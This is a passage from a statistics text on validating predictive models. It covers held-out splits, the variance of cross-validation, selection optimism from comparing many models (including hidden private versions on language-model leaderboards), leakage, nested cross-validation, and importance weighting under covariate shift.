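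This spreads the training cases well, but it places every held-out plant between two training plants. The effect is largest for flexible models. A quartic fitted to the five chosen plants has an expected error of 2.95 on the other five. If the nursery swaps the two parts, the quartic has to extrapolate to ages 1 and 10, and its expected error rises to 16.1. The same swap raises the line's expected error from 1.34 to 1.51.

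Whether the held-out score of 2.95 is misleading depends on which plants the nursery wants to predict. It is a reasonable guide for seedlings between one and ten weeks old. For an eleven-week seedling, the same quartic has an expected squared error of about 37, which can't be seen from the held-out score. A designed split also produces only one result, so it can't show how much that result would change under a different split.

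### What the proportions trade

A larger part A brings the fitted models closer to the final one but leaves fewer points to score them. In the running example, the third term needs 17 points in A, which leaves three in B. With that split, the three-term model leads by about 0.004 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference rises from 0.29 to about 0.4.

Holding out so few points can also hide strong effects. The regularity criterion wrongly selects the empty model over the one-term model in about 8 percent of samples with ten points in B and about 20 percent with three, although the first term contributes more than all the others together. A modeller who expects a few strong terms therefore has reason to keep B fairly large. No single split of 20 points, whatever its proportions, is reliable for deciding on weak terms.

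### Error bars on cross-validated scores

Cross-validation uses the sample more fully than a single split, but its scores are still uncertain. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) examined this uncertainty in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to predict a diagnosis or a mental state. Across 642 studies, the median sample size was 89.

In earlier experiments that compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on large independent test sets, the cross-validated figure was at least 10 percentage points too high about 5 percent of the time, and at least 10 points too low equally often. Varoquaux found errors of similar size in simulations with 100 cases and a classifier whose true accuracy was 75 percent. Even testing a fixed classifier on 100 independent cases would give a range of about 7 points either way. Cross-validation gives a wider range because the classifier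 also varies with the training data.

Scores varied similarly in a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers scored each entry on one group of 30 people and another of 28, and the two accuracies differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. Varoquaux halves this difference to get the error of a single score, but for two independent errors of equal size the correct divisor is √2, which gives about 11 points. The competition is also weaker evidence than its many entries suggest, because they were all scored on the same 58 people.

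Researchers often use the spread of scores across folds as an error bar. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on this spread were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. The folds are not independent, since their training sets overlap and a case held out in one fold helps train the models in the others.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the held-out errors can correct this for every kind of data. For n cases in folds of m, they write the variance of the cross-validated score as

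v/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

Here v is the variance of the held-out error (squared error or another loss) on one case, ω is the covariance between the errors on two cases in the same fold, which are predicted by the same fitted model, and γ is the covariance between the errors on two cases in different folds.

In the proof, the only usable estimators are weighted sums of products of held-out errors. The expected value of each product is μ² plus v, ω or γ, where μ is the average error. To get the right amounts of v, ω and γ, the weights on the three kinds of product must total 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, so all the weights must add up to 1. But they must add up to 0 for μ² to cancel, so no set of weights can meet both requirements.

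The result also covers leave-one-out, and repeating the procedure with new folds doesn't avoid it, because every run uses the same data. In simulations with 30 inputs, Bengio and Grandvalet found that γ contributed a large share of the variance when samples were small. When the data contained outliers, its share was comparable to that of v even with about 20 cases per coefficient. The theorem means that an error bar needs some justification beyond the scores, though it doesn't rule out good estimates under extra assumptions.

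### Which error cross-validation estimates

The nursery wants to know the true error of the line it has just fitted. In *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that under ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates this error less well than it estimates the average error of lines fitted to other samples of the same size.

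Kondo's leave-one-out shortcut computes each held-out error from an ordinary residual and a leverage, so for fixed inputs the cross-validated score depends only on the residuals. The fitted line's true error depends on its coefficients, which are independent of the residuals when the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with equal variance. A sample that happens to produce an unusually good line therefore doesn't tend to produce an unusually low score. The same holds for a held-out split and for Cp.

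This matters less for choosing a method than for certifying a particular model. A researcher deciding whether to fit lines or quadratics to samples of ten seedlings needs the average error over such samples. But a hospital about to use one fitted rule needs to know that rule's error, which a fresh final test set measures more directly.

Bates and colleagues also tested the usual confidence interval, which treats the n held-out errors as independent. They simulated 90 cases with 1,000 inputs each, four of which were useful. The intervals missed the true error 31 percent of the time instead of the intended 10 percent, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

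Their remedy is a form of nested cross-validation, different from the model-tuning method of the same name. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the whole cross-validation on resampled parts of the data. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) points out that this takes many runs, each with many model fits. The simulations support the wider intervals, but the method can't supply information that a small sample lacks.

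### Stability and covariance between folds

The usual advice to use five or ten folds is a compromise between two concerns. With few folds, each model trains on much less data than the final one. Many people also assume that using many folds makes the average noisier, because the training sets are almost identical. Recent theory supports the first concern more clearly than the second.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, divide the mean squared error of cross-validation into two main parts. The first is instability, the expected squared difference between the average true error of the fold models and the true error of the model fitted to all the data. The second is the covariance between the folds' scores. They show that no number of folds is best for every method, because some methods are unstable and need large training sets, while for others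 covariance is the main problem.

Their example of the latter is the majority rule, which ignores the inputs and predicts the most common class in the training data. With 20 cases, ten from each class, leaving out any case makes the other class the majority, so the leave-one-out error is 100 percent. If one case switched class, making the division 11–9, the error estimate would fall to 45 percent. When the classes are equally common in the population, the rule's true error is 50 percent either way, and an exact tie occurs in about 18 percent of samples. Three folds achieve the best possible rate for this rule.

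Nachum and colleagues also derived limits on how accurately k-fold cross-validation can estimate the error rate of methods that minimise training error. Testing a fixed classifier on n fresh cases estimates its error rate with a mean squared error of order 1/n. For cross-validation of any method that minimises training error, the mean squared error in the worst case over possible populations is at least of order √k/n. For some of these methods it is of order k/n, no better than holding out a single fold. These are worst cases with unspecified constants, so they don't predict the error on a particular dataset.

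O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, reach a more favourable view of leave-one-out by studying the average behaviour of more stable methods. They follow each case through its two roles, as a held-out case and as a training case, and separate the variance of the score into two parts:

variance = sampling variance + split noise/R

The sampling variance comes from which cases happened to be in the sample, and the split noise from how the modeller assigned them to folds. R is the number of times the modeller repeats the procedure with new folds. The formula is exact for K-fold cross-validation.

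For stable methods, the leading part of the variance of the cross-validation estimate doesn't depend on the number of folds. Leave-one-out has no split noise, since there is only one way to split the data, and it usually has the lowest variance of any number of folds. In simulations with 250 cases, O'Connell and Speiser found that the variance of both squared-error measures they tested fell steadily from two folds to leave-one-out. The majority rule near a tie violates the stability condition, because one case can change all its predictions, so it isn't a counterexample.

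K-fold cross-validation also uses the data more evenly than the same number of independent random splits. With ten random splits that each hold out 10 percent of the data, about 35 percent of cases are never held out, while others are held out several times. This unevenness makes the part of the variance that comes from the held-out cases 1.9 times as large as under ten-fold cross-validation, which takes the same amount of computing.

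The advice on how many folds to use can depend on the performance measure. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only patients in the same fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons. In the same simulations, the AUC varied less with five folds than with ten.

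### What repeated splits add

Eve and colleagues tested how much precision a modeller gains by splitting the same data repeatedly. They express the result as a sample gain, the factor by which a single held-out part would have to grow to give an equally precise score. Each split held out 20 percent of the data.

In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, 200 splits gave a gain of about 5 for ridge regression and for an ensemble of trees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method based on random features. On real images and text, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. Researchers commonly stop at five splits, which is enough to hold out each case once, but stopping there lost some precision in all these experiments.

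Repetition can give a gain of 15, even though the whole sample is only five times as large as the held-out part, because it averages over models as well as cases. One fitted network may get a case wrong by accident, so averaging over 200 networks gives a steadier measure of how hard that case is. Ridge regression gives nearly the same model each time, so its gain stops near 5. The gain leaves out the variation in the models' true errors, so it overstates how precisely repetition measures the method as a whole.

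A modeller can predict the benefit of more splits after running a few. Eve and colleagues take the cases that two splits both hold out, correlate the two models' errors on them, and multiply the correlation by the held-out share. If this redundancy is ω, the gain from K splits is roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω). When ω is 0.1, 20 splits give a gain of 6.9 and 200 splits give 9.6, and the gain cannot exceed 10 however many splits are used. Across 663 simulated settings, the redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain.

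Repeating the split can also change which model ranks first. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa usually did better, but BERT had slightly higher average accuracy because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn at all. A single split seldom showed one of these failures, so it ranked BERT first in only 24 percent of runs. Using twenty splits raised that figure to 56 percent, while using a larger held-out part never brought it above 18 percent. A developer who can spot a failed run and repeat it might still prefer XLM-RoBERTa, so average accuracy isn't necessarily the right basis for the choice.

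The limits of repeating the split are clearest in the running example, where the modeller compares the two-term and three-term models by fitting them to halves of the data.

| Splits averaged | Standard deviation of the difference | Samples in which two terms score better |
|---|---|---|
| One, scored on B | 0.29 | 51% |
| One, scored in both directions | 0.25 | 52% |
| Many random halves | About 0.14 | About 73% |

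Averaging many splits removes about three-quarters of the variance. The remaining standard deviation of 0.14 is nearly four times the expected difference, and more splits can't reduce it because it comes from the 20 points themselves. Baygin and colleagues note that repeating the split shows how sensitive a result is to the partition but adds no new patients.

Repeating the split also makes the choice of model more consistent without making it better. The two-term model now wins in about 73 percent of samples because every fit uses only ten points, too few for the third term to help. If the same model wins in split after split, the reason may therefore be that the chosen proportions bias the choice.

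### The one-standard-error rule

When several models have similar scores, modellers often choose the simplest. Leo Breiman and colleagues gave a precise rule for this in their 1984 book on classification and regression trees. The modeller finds the lowest cross-validated score, estimates its standard error, and chooses the simplest model whose score is no more than one standard error above the minimum.

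In the running example, the expected ten-fold scores are 2.32 with no terms, 1.38 with one, 1.184 with two and 1.177 with three. The standard error with 20 points is about 0.37, so the limit is 1.55. The one-standard-error rule therefore picks the one-term model, whose error after refitting is 1.37, compared with 1.16 for the best model. This difference of 0.21 is much larger than the 0.01 difference between two and three terms.

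The rule is so cautious here because it uses the standard error of a single score, although the models were scored on the same cases. An alternative is to use the standard error of the difference between their scores. For a term with a standardised coefficient of z, the improvement in the ten-fold score is about (σ²/n)(z² − 2.1), and its estimated standard error is about (σ²/n) × 2|z|. The rule then includes the term only if the improvement exceeds its standard error, which requires |z| above about 2.8.

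This version accepts a given useless term in about 0.6 percent of samples, compared with about 15 percent when the modeller takes the lowest score. It also accepts the useful second term in only 30 percent of samples, down from 78 percent. The rule makes sense if extra terms are expensive to measure or false discoveries have serious consequences. For prediction alone, one standard error is an arbitrary cut-off, with no theoretical guarantee that it gives the lowest error.

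### Averaging models instead of choosing one

If the data can't separate two models, the modeller can keep both and average their predictions. For an outcome y and predictions f₁ and f₂, the squared error of the average is

½(y − f₁)² + ½(y − f₂)² − ¼(f₁ − f₂)²

The average's error is never higher than the mean of the two models' separate errors, and the gain grows with the disagreement between the models. The average can even have a lower error than either model. For example, averaging the two-term and three-term models keeps half of the third coefficient, which loses some of the signal but fits only a quarter as much of the noise variance. The average's expected error on new outcomes is 1.14, compared with 1.17 and 1.16 for the separate models.

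Including a poor model in the average can still raise the error. Averaging the three-term and ten-term models gives an expected error of 1.24, compared with 1.16 for the three-term model alone and 1.50 for the ten-term model alone. Modellers therefore often give better models more weight. One method makes the weights proportional to e^(−AIC/2), and another, called stacking, chooses them by cross-validation. Estimating the weights brings back some of the noise that averaging is meant to reduce. For the two-term and three-term models, equal weights are good enough, because the ideal weight on the larger model is 0.56 and using it instead of 0.5 lowers the error by less than 0.001.

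A scientist also can't learn from an average whether the third term is real, since the average includes the term at half its size. And all the averaged models are fitted to data from the same sample. The nursery's ten seedlings happened to grow slightly faster than is typical, so averaging lines fitted to different parts of that sample would still tend to give a growth rate near 2.1 cm a week instead of 2.

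## Comparing too many models on the same held-out data

Suppose 91 classifiers guess at random between two equally common classes, and we score them all on the same 30 held-out cases. Each has a true accuracy of 50 percent, but the highest score will average about 72 percent. The extra 22 points come from picking the highest of 91 scores, each with a standard error of about 9 points. This gap, called selection optimism, is why the chosen model needs a final test set.

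The next table gives the average score of the best guesser in other cases.

| Held-out cases | Best of 10 | Best of 91 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64% | 72% | 79% |
| 300 | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 51% | 52% | 53% |

For K equally good models with independent scores, the optimism is somewhat less than √(2 ln K) standard errors, so it grows slowly with the number of models. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of held-out cases, so quadrupling the cases halves it.

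Selection optimism is smaller when the models resemble each other. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the optimism is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. With ρ = 0.9 and 30 cases, the best of the 91 guessers averages 57 percent, the same as the best of 91 independent guessers on 300 cases. Real differences in quality also reduce the optimism. If one of the 91 classifiers were right 90 percent of the time while the rest guessed, it would nearly always win, and the winning score would average about 90 percent.

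The optimism can be much larger if the modeller uses the scores to build new models. Suppose we reverse the answers of every guesser that scored below 50 percent and then let all 91 vote. The majority vote will be right on about 92 percent of the same 30 cases, though its true accuracy is still 50 percent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rates. For k models fixed in advance and n held-out cases, the largest error in any score is of order √(log k/n). When each model can depend on earlier scores, this error can reach order √(k/n).

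### Ivakhnenko's model of the British economy

Multilayered GMDH also builds on earlier scores, because each layer combines the polynomials that did best on part B. Ivakhnenko's 1971 model of the British economy, the example from the opening section, used only three held-out points. By the sixth layer, where it reached its reported error of 2.71 percent, the method had compared 546 polynomials on those points, 91 in each layer. With so many candidates and so few points, some can score well by chance. If 91 candidates made independent, normally distributed errors with a mean square of 1, the lowest mean squared error among them would average about 0.04 on three points, compared with just under 0.5 on 30. Ivakhnenko's candidates were not independent, which reduces the effect, but every layer after the first started from polynomials already chosen to match the same three points.

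The three points were not fully held out either. Ivakhnenko first fitted a cubic trend to each variable over all 15 years and then modelled the relative departures from trend, so the trends depended partly on the held-out years. He also appears to have used all the data to find the 14 inputs most strongly correlated with the output, an economic index, since the paper describes that step before it describes dividing the data.

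The held-out points were also unusually easy to predict. Ivakhnenko put the ten points with the most variation in the training part and the three with the least in the held-out part. The index was within 0.9 percent of its trend at all three held-out points, but up to 4.2 percent away from it in the training part.

The forecast for 1969 is better evidence because that was the only year outside the model's data. The model correctly predicted that the index would be above trend, but it predicted 1.77 percent above and the true value was 0.77 percent above. The trend alone was closer.

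One forecast isn't enough to determine which method is better, because two equally good methods would each be closer about half the time. But it can still count against a claim of great precision. The 2.71 percent is probably relative to the departures from trend, since Ivakhnenko puts the error of linear equations above 100 percent. If so, an error larger than the departure itself is hard to reconcile with that figure. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because Ivakhnenko used the actual 1969 values of the model's current-year inputs. The result was also sensitive to rounding, since reproducing it requires coefficients with at least 15 decimal places.

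### When the search fits the held-out part

GMDH researchers later recognised part of this problem. Anastasakis and Mort describe another GMDH model of the British economy, by Ivakhnenko and Kostenko, which used an external criterion to decide how many equations to include. They warn that this criterion needs a separate data set, because an exhaustive search turns it into an internal criterion that selects the more complex model.

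The running example shows how this happens. Split its 20 points into matching halves, and let a and b be the coefficients that A and B would each give to a term. Including the term with coefficient a changes the score on B by

(a − b)² − b² = a² − 2ab

The score falls if b has the same sign as a and is more than half as large. For a useless term, a and b are independent noise, and this happens 35 percent of the time.

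With ten points in each half, a model can have up to ten terms, four useful and six useless. A search through every combination includes about two useless terms on average, and at least one in 93 percent of samples. After refitting to all 20 points, the useless terms raise the error on new outcomes by about 0.18. A search by training error would include all six and raise it by 0.30. Holding out B still gives some protection, but much less than before, because the search chose the terms to fit B, even though it fitted their coefficients to A.

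### Leakage before the split

Leakage occurs when information from the held-out cases reaches the model before they are used to score it. Choosing inputs on the whole sample is an especially harmful form. We can see this in the running example with repeated random halves, where adding a term changes the average held-out score by about 0.05 × (3 − z²), and z² measures how strongly the term fits the whole sample.

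For a useless term chosen in advance, z² averages 1, so the score rises by 0.10, which correctly counts against the term. If the modeller first picks the strongest of 16 useless terms using all 20 points, z² averages 4.5 and the score falls by 0.075. With 100 useless terms to pick from, it falls by 0.235. A modeller who relies on the held-out score would then keep a term with no effect. Repeating the split doesn't help, because the modeller chose the term using the held-out cases of every split.

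Gene-expression studies often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) showed that, in published cancer data, a rule based on a few genes could have a cross-validated error of zero when researchers had chosen the genes using every patient. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes again using only the training patients in each fold, the error was no longer zero.

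The remedy is to redo the choice of inputs and the trends inside each training part, as the earlier rule requires for scaling.

Related records can also leak information across a split. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If segments from one person fall on both sides of the split, a classifier can succeed by recognising the person. For a claim about new people, all of a person's segments must stay on the same side, and the sample size is 30, not 600.

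### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation also gives an optimistic estimate of error when the modeller uses it to choose a model and then reports the chosen model's score. Varma and Simon (2006) showed this with simulated data in which the two classes did not differ. The best settings for a classifier often had a cross-validated error well below 50 percent, but the chosen classifier did no better than chance on new cases. Nested cross-validation removed most of the bias.

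Nested cross-validation puts the whole process of choosing a model inside another cross-validation:

1. Divide the sample into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Use ordinary cross-validation on the remaining cases to compare all the candidates.
3. Refit the best candidate to all of those remaining cases.
4. Score it on the outer fold that was set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every outer fold, and average the scores.
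6. Run the selection once more on the whole sample to get the final model.

Nested cross-validation scores each chosen model on an outer fold that was not used to choose it, so its estimate for the 91 guessers would average 50 percent.

Nested cross-validation takes many more fits than ordinary cross-validation. With Kₒ outer folds, Kᵢ inner folds and L candidates, the first five steps require Kₒ(KᵢL + 1) fits. For 91 candidates and five folds at each level, that is 2,280 fits, compared with 455 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Step 6 adds 456 more.

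The estimate is also noisy in small samples, and somewhat pessimistic. With 20 cases and five folds at each level, the inner fits use only about 13 cases, while the final model uses 20. The selected model may also differ between outer folds, so the result describes the selection procedure, not the final model. Nesting corrects the reported error, but the final model is the same one that ordinary cross-validation would choose. Baygin and colleagues add that nesting offers little to someone who has fixed the model in advance and has a large, untouched test set.

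### Overtuning

An optimistic score does not affect the choice of model if the best model still scores highest. It is worse if the search finds a good model and then replaces it with one that only looks better. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reports that Cawley and Talbot (2010) saw this happen in synthetic data, where the held-out score kept improving while the test error got worse, but that their evidence from real data was more limited.

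Schneider and colleagues call this overtuning. They study the search for hyperparameters, settings a modeller fixes before training, such as the weight of a penalty. At each point in the search, the current choice is the setting with the lowest held-out error so far. Overtuning is its true error minus the lowest true error of any setting that has been the current choice up to that point.

Suppose a search makes three successive choices, with held-out errors of 20, 18 and 17 percent and true errors of 22, 19 and 20 percent. The last choice's held-out error is 3 points too optimistic, but the overtuning is only 1 point, because the second choice's true error was 1 point lower. Stopping at the second choice would have reduced the true error by 3 points from the first, so the search lost a third of the possible improvement. This fraction is the relative overtuning. When it exceeds 1, the final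 model is worse than the first.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning experiments and found no overtuning in about 60 percent of runs and a relative overtuning above 1 in about 10 percent. These shares exclude the 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score, because relative overtuning is unstable when the possible gain is close to zero. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15 percent had a relative overtuning above 1.

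They then looked more closely at 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 random settings on samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. In their statistical model, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times lowered the odds of any overtuning by 38 percent compared with a single 80/20 split. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 lowered the odds by 47 percent. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a penalised linear model.

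Some apparent remedies work less well. In an earlier study that Schneider and colleagues review, holding out an extra set for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search. In their own analysis, stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding better settings.

### Why large benchmarks have held up better

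Image-recognition researchers spent nearly a decade comparing models on the same public test pictures. If they had mostly been fitting those pictures, their later models should have improved much less on new pictures than on the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by following the original procedures to collect 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

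Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The newest models, which had the most opportunity to benefit from reuse of the old test set, lost less accuracy than older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to the new pictures being slightly harder.

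Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly check their models on one held-out set, which determined a public ranking, but a separate set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

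Large test sets explain much of this. Suppose 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 75.6 percent, are tested on the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers used for comparisons. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will on average be only about 0.6 percentage points above 75.6 percent.

Similarity between models reduces the optimism further. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of pictures. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 62 percent. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.6, which lowers the optimism from 0.6 points to about 0.4. Researchers also tend to build on the best published model and ignore failed attempts, so they use much less of the information in the scores than the voting trick does.

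These results are weak evidence about small samples. If the same 1,000 models were compared on 30 cases, the best score would be about 15 points too high even with a correlation of 0.6.

### A reusable held-out set

A modeller who has to compare many models can also limit how much each comparison reveals about the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a reusable holdout, in which only a program has access to these data. The program compares each model's training score with its held-out score. If the two differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times.

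The noise defeats the voting trick, which depends on knowing whether each guesser scored slightly above or below 50 percent. According to Mania and colleagues, noisy answers allow quadratically more questions in the worst case than exact answers do. The possible error then grows like √(√k/n) instead of √(k/n).

The method still needs a large held-out set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its error bound for k questions and n cases is √(√k/n). For 91 questions, this is about 0.01 with 50,000 cases but 0.56 with 30, which is too loose to be useful for an accuracy. The Ladder, a related method for competitions, gives contestants a new score only when they clearly beat their previous best.

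### Private tests on language-model leaderboards

The bias from picking the best of many models is harder to correct when outsiders don't know how many models a company tried. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model there and published only the best result. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

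To measure the effect of luck, *The Leaderboard Illusion* submitted two identical copies of one of its authors' own models, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but such noise is the source of selection optimism. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 points. The better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

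The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that such results depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. On the usual rating scale, a model rated 11 points above another is expected to win 51.6 percent of their comparisons. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had models on it.

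LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. New votes are unbiased, but if the earlier votes still count towards the score, the new ones only dilute the bias. After 3,000 private votes and 3,000 new ones, half of the original bias would remain. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows companies to test several versions before a release, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes.

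In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden model versions would be enough to undermine a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. In their examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

The similarity between models' results is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one model and scored them on two tests, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. Across all the questions, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the ranking gave both tests equal weight, so most of the noise in the final scores came from the shorter test, where the versions differed more, and the correlation between those scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the longer test, rather than single questions,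 as randomly sampled, so the correction also depends on what counts as a new test.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their scores on fixed tests. Among 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different providers, only three leads, including the top model's, passed an ordinary significance test, even with no allowance for hidden versions. The top model's lead would remain significant with up to 17 hidden versions if their scores had correlations of at least 0.56, or with only eight after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Most of the leads were therefore too small to support a claim, however many hidden versions there were. Where the number does matter, they suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many versions they tested, or score the chosen model again on data not used to choose it.

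## When the whole sample is unrepresentative

The nursery's line has a leave-one-out error of 1.13, almost the same as its true error for new greenhouse seedlings. For customers who plant outdoors, where seedlings grow 1.5 cm a week, its true error is 12.9. No split of the ten plants could have revealed this difference, because all ten came from the greenhouse.

In general, let p be the distribution that the sample came from and q the distribution of the cases where the model will be used. A part held out at random estimates the average loss under p, but the true error is the average loss under q. For a given model f and a loss L, such as squared error, the two differ by

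∫ L(y, f(x)) [q(x, y) − p(x, y)] dx dy

This expression doesn't include the sample size. A larger sample, repeated splits and nested cross-validation all estimate the average under p more precisely, but they don't change the gap for a given model. Comparing the two halves of the sample doesn't reveal the gap either. The lines fitted to the odd and even ages have growth rates of 2.18 and 1.99 cm a week, which are close enough to do well on the unbiasedness criterion, but both lines are far too steep for outdoor plants.

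A sample can be unrepresentative in two ways. Its mix of inputs may differ from the target population's, for example if it has too few plants of one kind. Or the relationship between inputs and outcome may differ, as it does when greenhouse data are used to predict outdoor growth. A modeller can sometimes correct for a different mix using the sample alone, but not for a different relationship.

### Weighting the rare cases

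Suppose the nursery now measures 100 plants, 95 in the greenhouse and 5 outdoors, and records where each one grew. Half of its customers' plants will be outdoors. Place is now one of the inputs, so the relationship between inputs and outcome is the same in the sample as in use, and only the mix is wrong. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this assumption, called covariate shift, to Shimodaira (2000). The remedy is to weight each case by

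w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Averaging w(x)L over the sampled population gives the average of L over the target population, because multiplying p by q/p gives q. Each outdoor plant gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each greenhouse plant a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied these weights to choosing a model. The modeller fits and holds out as usual but multiplies each held-out error by its weight before averaging. In the form given by *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023), with k parts and nⱼ cases in part j, the score is

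(1/k) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f₍₋ⱼ₎(xᵢ))

where the inner sum runs over the cases in part j, and f₍₋ⱼ₎ is the model fitted without them.

The weights can change which model scores best. A least-squares line that ignored place, fitted to many plants in the same proportions, would give a growth rate of 1.975 cm a week. If the nursery also used the weights in fitting, the rate would be 1.75 cm a week.

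| Growth rate (cm a week) | Error in greenhouse | Error outdoors | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.975 | 1.02 | 9.69 | 1.46 | 5.36 |
| 1.75 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 |

Ordinary validation selects the first line and weighted validation the second, which is better for the nursery's customers.

A model with a separate growth rate for each place would beat both lines without any weights in the fitting. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* reports the general criticism that a complex enough model makes importance weighting unnecessary. The paper replies that very complex models have a large variance, so the modeller still has to choose the model's complexity, and the ordinary cross-validation score is biased for that choice. Weights can therefore be necessary for validation even if the modeller doesn't use them for fitting.

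The modeller also needs to know the weights. The nursery can get them from its sales records, but estimating p and q separately is hard with dozens of inputs. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate the ratio directly.

### What the weights cost

A weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of

(Σw)² / Σw²

cases, if the errors vary equally in both groups. For the nursery's 100 plants, this effective sample size is 10,000/526, or 19. Unlimited greenhouse plants would raise it only to 20, while five more outdoor plants would raise it to 36.

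The weighted score can also have a skewed distribution on small samples, as Kouw and Loog (2018) showed in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*. If the nursery holds out 20 of its 100 plants at random, 32 percent of splits have no outdoor plants in the held-out part. In those splits, the weighted score of the 1.975 line averages 0.54 instead of 5.36, while the 1.75 line averages 1.79, so the nursery would usually choose the wrong line. In another 26 percent of splits, the held-out part has two or more outdoor plants, and the 1.975 line averages at least 10.2. Stratifying by place would put exactly one outdoor plant in each fifth of the data, but the result would still depend on those five plants.

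*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance with a control variate, a quantity that has a known expected value and tends to rise and fall with the score. One candidate would be the average weight, which should be 1. An average of 0.53 indicates that the held-out part has no outdoor plants and that the score is probably too low. The paper reports that cross-validation then selects better settings.

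Another option is to weaken the weights by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the nursery's effective sample size rises to 72, but the outdoor plants get only 19 percent of the total weight instead of half. The best power depends on how severe the shift is, how noisy the data are and how wrong the model is, none of which the modeller knows. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (August 2026) therefore proposes averaging models fitted with different powers instead of selecting one, just as the two-term and three-term models were averaged when 20 points were too few to tell which was better.

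Weights can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If the nursery had measured no outdoor plants, their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. The greenhouse data would be equally compatible with an outdoor error of 1 or 100.

### Cases that come in groups

A sample can also be unrepresentative because its cases are more closely related to each other than to the cases the model will be used on. Suppose the nursery grows 50 seedlings of the same age in five trays of ten. Because the soil differs, the average seedling height varies between trays with a variance of 3 cm², and heights within a tray vary around its average with a variance of 1 cm². Each tray also has a thermometer, whose reading identifies the tray but is unrelated to growth.

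One model predicts the average plant height in the tray with the closest thermometer reading. Another predicts the average height of all the plants, without using the thermometer readings.

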